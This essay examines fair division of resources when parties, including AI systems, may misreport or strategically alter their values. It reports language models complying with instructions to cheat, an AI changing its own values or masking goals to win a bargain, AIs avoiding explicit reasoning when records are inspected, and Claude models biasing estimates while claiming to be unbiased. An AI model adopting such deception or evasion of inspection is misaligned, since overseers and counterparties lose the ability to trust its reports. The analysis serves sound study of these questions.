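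In a further experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar, earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who chose an agent to decide how much to give away tended to pick the agents who would give least. But delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. The paper's own experiment found that delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss.

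Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and language models. Participants asked for about as much cheating from the models as from the humans, but the models complied more often. When instructed to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests in this task and a tax-evasion task, even though refusing cost them money. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. General reminders about honesty worked well only on GPT-4 in the die-roll task.

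These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But a model that refuses to lie wouldn't protect B, because a delegate that really wants 61/39 can ask for it without lying.

The experiments show that many people will take an easy opportunity to gain through a delegate, but not how often they would do so in a division. The die-roll participants could earn at most 60 cents, and they took the money from the experimenters, not from a rival who might also send a distorted delegate. No one inspected the agents on a rival's behalf. The tax task did have a victim, because undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. On average, participants in that task intended human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and machine agents 82.9 per cent.

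### The agent that makes itself angry

An AI party may not need a delegate, because it could change its own values. Wei Dai discussed this possibility on LessWrong in 2025 with Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI. Dai had mentioned secure joint construction, in which one party watches the building of the machine that will replace the other. Ngo answered that this would help only if the machine's code contained an explicit utility function, and that even then the party being replaced might gain by changing the function.

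In Ngo's example, A tells B that A should get more cake because A gets very angry otherwise. This may start as a lie, but A could then use the joint construction to turn itself into an agent that really does get angry, and so "prove" that it was always like this.

How much the anger helps depends on how A and B divide the cake. Under a rule that scales every valuation to 100 points, A gains nothing by wanting everything more strongly. But if the parties bargain freely, A could become an agent that would rather fight than accept less than 60 points. A loses nothing by this change as long as B gives in, because A then never gets angry, but if B has made the same change, they fight.

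Dai replied that a merger between two AIs couldn't then rely on what each one reports, or even on an accurate reading of its current utility function. The two sides would have to agree on a way to discover each other's real utility functions, perhaps from records or reconstructions of their training. Dai also thought that a superintelligent AI could probably guess another AI's real values quite well from historical knowledge and simulations, which would make lying less of a problem.

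Ngo was doubtful because, if two AIs are equally intelligent, one can put as much intelligence into deception as the other puts into detecting it. B could look at how A behaved when it was less intelligent, but if A behaves differently now, B can't easily tell whether A has sincerely changed or has become better at hiding its goals. Ngo added that if B could discover A's real values this way, it wouldn't need the joint construction. That seems too strong, since B would still want assurance that A's successor will act on those values and that A will give up its resources.

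Another commenter suggested that AIs might learn to reveal their internals verifiably to any AI that did the same, and so have no use for deception. This would expose an agent that was masking its goals, but not the angry agent, which isn't hiding anything. Even perfect transparency also can't distinguish an AI that came to care less about L through ordinary experience from one that made itself care less to get a better deal. The two may now be identical, so B would have to find out why each one changed.

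### When convenient values are costly

A distorted delegate does A no harm if it immediately hands over the share it obtains, as a divorce lawyer does, but it could do A great harm if it keeps the share and manages it according to its own values.

Suppose L and R are equal areas of land. A values an acre of L as much as four acres of R, but a delegate that values L and R at 61/39 would trade an acre of L for anything above 1.56 acres of land like R. An outsider with enough of that land could acquire the delegate's whole share at this rate. The delegate would consider the trade fair, but A would be left with about 26 points.

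Small distortions are much safer. A delegate at 79/21 refuses any offer below 3.76 acres, so it makes a bad exchange only if the offer is between 3.76 and 4 acres, and A then loses less than 6 per cent of its points. Suppose an outsider makes one offer for the delegate's whole share, equally likely to be anything from zero to four acres of land like R for each acre of L. An honest delegate would never accept. The table shows how A does with different delegates if B's delegate is honest.

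| Delegate's value for L | A's points from the division | Average loss from the later offer | A's final points, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (honest) | 57.1 | 0 | 57.1 |
| 79 | 57.6 | 0.1 | 57.5 |
| 77 | 58.4 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| 70 | 61.5 | 5.3 | 56.2 |
| 61 | 66.1 | 12.3 | 53.9 |

A does best with a delegate at about 77, and any value below about 74 leaves it worse off than an honest delegate would. These numbers depend on the offers, but the pattern is more general. A slightly distorted delegate makes mistakes only when A is almost indifferent between the options, so the loss from these mistakes starts near zero and grows quickly as the distortion increases. But the gain from the division is roughly proportional to the distortion from the start. A rule that made delegates keep their shares would therefore discourage large distortions but not small ones.

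A could try to avoid this loss by forbidding its delegate to trade, or by giving it values that revert to 80/20 after the division. Inspectors could look for clauses like these and insist that the division use the later values. But A might dismiss the delegate and take the land, so the rule would have to stop principals from taking control of their own shares for as long as the delegates' choices mattered. That would also hurt honest principals, who would have to leave their shares under the control of delegates that may have their values slightly wrong.

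An AI that has permanently changed itself can't easily escape its new values, which will govern everything it does with its share. Whether this deters it depends on what it changed. An agent that now cares less about L will sell L for less than its original values would justify. But Ngo's angry agent still wants cake as much as before, so it may use its share just as the original would have.

### Tracing where the values came from

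If inspectors can't rely on what a delegate now values, they could use a provenance check to find out how it got those values. A principal is supposed to choose its delegate's values, so proof that A chose them wouldn't be suspicious, but evidence of A's reasons could be. For example, the records might show that A estimated B's valuation and then calculated which delegate would do best against it.

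A delegate's training history may look innocent even if A has cheated. Suppose A trains a hundred delegates on accurate information about its tastes, and chance variation in training leaves them with values for L ranging from 60 to 95. A tests them against a simulation of B and sends the one that values L at 61. Nobody trained that delegate to understate its interest in L, so inspectors could discover the trick only by learning about the other 99.

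They would therefore need a complete record of A's relevant computing, not just the part that A offers them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a system for monitoring AI computing between rival states, including ones with the world's best hackers. The system would capture evidence of each machine-learning workload in a form that makes it impractical to substitute a different workload later, and it would have further safeguards against hidden workloads. It is meant to ensure that anyone who evades it will either very probably be caught or be able to do too little to matter.

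That standard is harder to meet when the concern is a delegate's values. A hidden workload too small to produce a dangerous AI system might still be large enough to change a delegate's value from 80 to 61. If the delegate is ordinary code, A needs no hidden computing, because someone can work out the best number on paper and type it in.

If the party is an AI, the inspectors could also read records of its reasoning and that of its predecessors. This would partly answer Ngo's objection that B can't tell sincere change from better masking, because B would have evidence of A's reasoning when it changed, not just its behavior. But the records would have to be complete and readable, and an AI that expected them to be read might avoid reasoning explicitly about the advantages of a change.

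### Building delegates together

A and B could avoid relying on A's records by building both delegates together. They would agree on a procedure for turning evidence about a principal into a valuation, run it once for each party while both watched, and use whatever delegates it produced. This would prevent A from entering a value of 61 directly, or from running the procedure a hundred times and choosing a favorite result.

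A could still mislead the procedure by answering falsely or, at a greater sacrifice, by making choices in advance for show. An AI could also change itself before the procedure began, and the procedure would then accurately copy its new values. Most people can't decide to want something less, but a group can change what it wants by changing who speaks for it. For instance, just before the builders arrive, a company could appoint a manager who really cares less about L.

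### Fixing a date for the values that count

The parties could agree to count only the values each of them held on a certain date. If that date has passed, A can gain nothing by changing itself, its manager or its delegate now, but it can still try to forge evidence of what it valued then.

A future date gives everyone time to prepare, but it may still help if it comes before the parties know much about each other. To choose 61, A has to know that B values L at about 60, and if it guesses wrong, it could lose more than the lie would gain. A party that knows little about its rivals therefore has good reason to be honest. This protection is weaker if A can guess B's tastes well, or if the rule allows misreports that can never hurt the party making them.

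Each party could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its delegate on the chosen date, so that it could later prove what the delegate valued then. But A could publish fingerprints of a hundred delegates with different values and later reveal only the most convenient one. To prevent this, the parties would need a register that accepted only one delegate from each of them, and some way to stop A from registering others under different names.

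The parties would also have to decide how to treat AI systems created after the date. If new systems counted as parties with whatever values they had, A could build one with convenient values and give it A's claim to the cake. The rule could instead count the values of whoever built the system. Ngo's related proposal, the generational contract, is for coalitions to balance the interests of older and newer agents. Ngo reasons that each generation wants the next to treat it well, and that agents can coordinate on history because there is only one past, while many futures are possible.

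A fixed date penalizes a party that honestly changes its mind. Suppose A valued L at 80 points on that date but now values it at 60 for reasons unrelated to the division. Adjusted winner, using the old valuations, would still give A 5/7 of L, now worth only 42.9 points to A. To prevent this, the rule could let either party reject the result and have both regions split in half. A would then get 50 points, and a party whose values hadn't changed would have no reason to reject the result.

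## Which preferences cannot be checked at all?

Some questions about what a party wants have no definite answer. If A has never settled how much more it cares about L than about R, several valuations may fit everything that is true of A, and no tool could show which is correct. A perfect tool would, however, reveal a valuation that A conceals, such as 80 points for L. Good enough inspectors could also find the valuation of a party that changes its mind, because it has a definite one on any given date.

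A can exploit this without lying. Suppose every value for L from 65 to 85 fits A equally well, and B values L at 60. Under adjusted winner, if A picks 65, it gets 80 per cent of L and B gets 52 points. If A picks 85, it gets 69 per cent of L and B gets 58.6 points. The referee has a good reason to let A pick a low number, because any number above 70 could leave A worse off than an equal split under one of the valuations that fit it. But A then gains by exaggerating how undecided it is. If it claims that 61 would fit too, inspectors have to show that 61 doesn't fit.

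### Unsettled, inconsistent and collective values

Parties may have no settled view about resources that nobody has reached yet, and further thought could lead them to different views. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment on a puzzle about risky choices. People disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. If A's eventual values depend on which arguments it hears, "what A would want on reflection" may describe many valuations.

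The safest response is to give each party half of each region and let them trade later. Half of everything is worth 50 points by any valuation, including one that A hasn't formed yet. But the parties don't benefit from their different tastes until they trade, and they may face the same temptation to misreport then.

Choices can also contradict each other. Suppose A takes 40 per cent of L over all of R when the offer mentions L first, but takes R when the offer mentions R first. The first choice implies that A values L at more than 71.4 points, and the second implies a lower value. No valuation fits both choices, even if inspectors record them perfectly. People do behave like this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of questions changed people's assessments of their own values, and the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

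A party may also be a company, a country or a coalition of AIs whose members disagree. Suppose A is a country with three equally large factions that value L at 95, 80 and 50. In a vote between any two shares of the cake, the middle faction is on the winning side, so the country acts like a single party that values L at 80.

This can fail when there are more than two regions. Suppose the country can have only one of the regions X, Y and Z. One faction ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three factions prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the country votes on X and Y first and then puts the winner against Z, it ends up with Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it ends up with X. So even if inspectors knew every citizen's preferences, they might not find a single ranking that belongs to the country.

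A group can adopt a procedure, such as a fixed order of votes, and treat the result as the group's preference. Inspectors can then check whether the group followed the procedure, though the group may have chosen it because it gives convenient results.

### The scale that no choice reveals

Even if inspectors knew every choice A and B would ever make, they would still have no common scale for comparing A's values with B's. Armstrong and Mindermann note that multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change which behaviour is best for it. B would make exactly the same choices if its values for L and R were 60 and 40 or 120 and 80.

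However, the difference matters to a referee who adds up utilities. When B's numbers are 60 and 40, giving L to A and R to B produces the largest total. When they are 120 and 80, giving B the whole cake does. The table shows what happens under several rules if someone doubles B's numbers, or adds 100 to A's utility for every outcome, including the one in which A gets nothing.

| Rule | B's numbers doubled | 100 added to all of A's |
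|---|---|---|
| Largest total | B gets the whole cake | No change |
| Leximin, without rescaling | A's share of L rises from 5/7 to all of it | A gets nothing |
| Maximum Nash welfare | No change | A's share of L falls from 5/6 to 5/24 |
| Adjusted winner, with the whole cake set at 100 and nothing at 0 | No change | No change |
| Market with equal budgets | No change | No change |

Doubling B's numbers doesn't change the Nash division, because it doubles the product for every possible division, so the same one still has the largest product. Adding a constant to B's numbers can change the division, so the parties must agree on what counts as zero. Nash's bargaining solution avoids this problem by subtracting the value each party would get without an agreement, which cancels out the constant.

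The market and cut-and-choose use only the parties' choices, so no rescaling can affect them. Rescaling doesn't affect proportionality or envy-freeness either, because they compare a party's value for one share only with its own value for another. It doesn't affect adjusted winner because the method fixes both ends of the scale, but the parties adopt that scale by convention, and it doesn't measure how much each of them cares. A party that would be devastated to lose the cake gets the same 100 points as one that would hardly notice. When adjusted winner gives A and B 57.1 points each, they are equally well off only on this conventional scale.

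Moral views can be even harder to put on a scale. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) points out that some moral theories may leave certain options incomparable, and that others may rank options without giving meaning to the differences between them. Adjusted winner needs those differences to be meaningful. Ord starts by looking for deals that each side ranks above no deal, so his analysis needs neither a common scale nor a common zero.

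### Inferring preferences from imperfect choices

Suppose inspectors ignore the scale and only want to know how A values L relative to R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the inspectors can't learn this even from a complete record of A's behaviour without assuming something about A's rationality.

Their model divides an agent into two parts. A reward function, r, records what the agent wants. A planner, p, which includes all the agent's biases and mistakes, turns r into behaviour, π, so p(r) = π. Observers who know π want to work out r, but for any r, some planner would produce the same π. The simplest such planner ignores r and always outputs π.

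If A always takes 40 per cent of L over all of R, for example, at least three explanations are possible:

- A values L at 80 and chooses what it prefers.
- A values L at 61 but has a bias that makes it act as if the value were 80.
- A values L at 20 and always chooses the option it likes less.

Watching A in more situations won't settle the matter, because a suitable planner can make each explanation predict the same choices everywhere.

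Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner p and the reward r. Any pair that produces π must contain enough information to generate it, and some absurd pairs contain little more. One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that picks the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does.

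Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't even let an observer tell whether the agent likes or dislikes its goals. Given a sensible planner and reward function, the observer can reverse the sign of both, which adds almost nothing to the program's length and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The sensible account is also probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last point informally but don't prove it, and their results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language.

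They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, which can't come from observation alone. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. The parties to a division would need to agree on their assumptions before any inspection. Otherwise, A could open the records of its past choices and then dismiss the inconvenient ones as mistakes.

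The proof concerns behaviour, so access to an AI's internals could help show whether a delegate compares its options or just follows a list of instructions. But inspectors would still have to interpret what they found. Suppose a delegate stores values of 80 for L and 20 for R, then multiplies the first by 0.39 before it compares offers. It bargains as if its values were 61 and 39. Even knowing exactly how it works, the inspectors have to decide whether the multiplication is part of its values or a flaw in how it pursues them. Everyone would probably agree on how to interpret a short program that picks the option with the highest score, but they may not agree on how to interpret a large neural network.

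### Do language models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large language models have coherent values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and they put each pair to it in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that best explained the model's choices, using the formula

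P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. On open-ended questions, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, though the probes were trained on the same choices. The probes show that a network encodes what it will choose, but not whether the choice expresses a value or a bias.

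In one of the most striking results, GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared lives from the same 11 countries using two rating scales, only one of which had a neutral option. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when it had one. The model may really be indifferent and have ranked the countries only because it had to choose, or it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

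In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three better and three worse variations of each, forming seven-step ladders. They then had models compare every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a step at least as often as the one below it. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the resulting sequences met this standard, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1 per cent. But when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent, but letting the GPT-5.4 models reason first raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points.

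This test is strict because a single dip fails the whole sequence. If each of the six moves up a ladder had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, about 60 per cent of sequences would pass. So the models' preferences have a clear overall direction but contain many local errors, and a valuation needs to be locally accurate.

The preferences a model expresses also depend on the setting. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models that were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no stated task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was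 2.47 times the lowest.

A shift of that size could cause serious trouble in a division. A delegate at 80/20 treats L as worth four times as much as R. Dividing that ratio by 2.47 moves the delegate to about 62/38, a shift almost as large as A's original misreport. The typical difference between two settings was a factor of about 1.55, which would still move the delegate to 72/28. Trhlik and colleagues don't determine whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected.

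Even stable choices may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of seven models' further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know what had been promised preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance, though promising a harmful outcome made the work worse. Urging the models to do well produced the better work in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they could have tried harder for the outcomes they preferred.

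In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' values do affect how they perform other tasks. They asked models to estimate quantities such as how many spots all living giraffes have, and mentioned that an estimate above (or below) some threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Most models' estimates shifted towards the donation. Claude models often revised their figures until they reached the side of the threshold that triggered it, while claiming to be unbiased. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The biases were often small, and Betley and colleagues partly inferred the models' values from the same behaviour those values were meant to explain.

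These results are compatible if a model's values influence some kinds of behaviour and not others. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, and estimated the models' preferences together with their tendencies to plan badly, repeat earlier moves or choose at random. Including these tendencies is an assumption about the planner, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. Preferences measured with 15 standard economics tests didn't consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others.

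B's inspectors should therefore watch A's delegate in realistic negotiations rather than rely on a questionnaire. The parties could also require every offer to use the same wording and format as the inspectors' tests, so that the delegate's preferences would need to be stable only in that setting.

### What would have happened without the deal

Some deals also depend on what a party would otherwise have done. One kind is Ord's moral trade, which is possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the global poor. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and both think this makes the world better.

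Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that this requires. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise. Victoria can show Paul her receipts, and both can put money in escrow. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. If there was a 40 per cent chance that Paul would have given up meat anyway, his promise is worth only 60 per cent as much to Victoria. But once they have made the deal, nobody can observe what Paul would have done without it, and Paul himself may not know.

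Cake division has the same problem whenever the rule depends on what the parties would get without an agreement. If both would get nothing, Nash's bargaining solution gives A 5/6 of L. If A convinces the referee that without an agreement A would get 20 points and B nothing, A's share rises to 23/24 of L, and B's score falls from 50 to 42.5. The referee can't tell whether A's claim is true by reading both parties' valuations.

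Such claims also encourage bad behaviour. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post that discusses Ord's idea, imagines a neighbour who plans to build a second storey that would block your view of the sea. If the view is worth more to you than the extension is to the neighbour, you could both gain if you paid the neighbour not to build. But you can't easily tell whether the neighbour wants the extension or only wants to be paid. Similarly, if there were a thriving market for promises to become vegetarian, some people might eat meat just so they could sell a promise to stop.

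Ord thinks that counterfactual trust is easiest over short periods, such as a year, and between friends or people of known character. Repeated dealings help with factual trust but may make counterfactual trust more difficult, because it is harder to say what someone would have been doing many years later. A long record from before anyone proposed a deal is useful evidence, as is a public procedure for making decisions. Outside evaluators can also estimate what would have happened, as they do in California's carbon market when they calculate how much a project would have emitted without the scheme. Prediction markets might help with large deals.

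Inspecting a party's values can help indirectly. If Paul sees no benefit in giving up meat for its own sake, Victoria can more easily believe that he wouldn't have given it up without an offer. If the party is an AI, inspectors could run copies of it that receive no offer and see what they do. This would be better evidence than anyone can get about Paul, but a copy might recognise the test, and the simulation might leave out events that would have changed the AI's decision.

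### Pressure to have simpler values

Parties whose values are definite and easy to check may get better deals, which gives others a reason to become more like them. Wei Dai raised this worry in the 2025 discussion with Richard Ngo. Agents with explicit utility functions could merge easily, so humans and AIs that share human values might feel pressure to become such agents, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. They might do so before they understood what their utility functions should be.

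Ngo thinks it matters more whether an agent's goals are legible, meaning easy for others to understand, than whether the agent maximises utility. Companies come fairly close to having one simple goal, shareholder value, which makes it easier for them to raise money and merge. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because they replaced each country's messy interests with the simpler interests of its rulers. If a small council controlled advanced AI, a dictator might bring their country into the coalition in return for a seat on the council, whereas a democracy might be torn over giving its current leader so much power.

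Ngo nevertheless gives three reasons to think that the pressure is limited:

- The universe is so large that there is a great deal of room for bargains that benefit everyone.
- Few existing agents want their goals to become much simpler, so they have a strong reason to cooperate to reduce this kind of competition.
- Even agents with very simple goals might honour Ngo's generational contract and spend some of their resources on the values of weaker predecessors.

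The last two reasons depend on agents coordinating, which may be hardest when some of them can gain an advantage by simplifying first. Another participant in the discussion wasn't persuaded by the first reason, because a small share of even a large universe won't satisfy someone who thinks twice as many resources are twice as good. But the same participant saw a stronger reason for optimism in the possibility that an AI could keep humans alive and later give them back their resources. The instruction to do this is quite simple, and it refers to what humans want without anyone having to write it down.

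Delegates could also relieve some of the pressure. Suppose A might, on further reflection, value L at anywhere from 70 to 90 points, and B insists on a fixed number. A can send a delegate that values L at 80 and get 5/7 of L, which will be worth 50 to 64.3 points to A, depending on where A's values settle. A doesn't have to simplify its own values, and it can use its share however it later thinks best. A merger is riskier because the new agent keeps the resources, so the parties may never recover anything they left out of its values.
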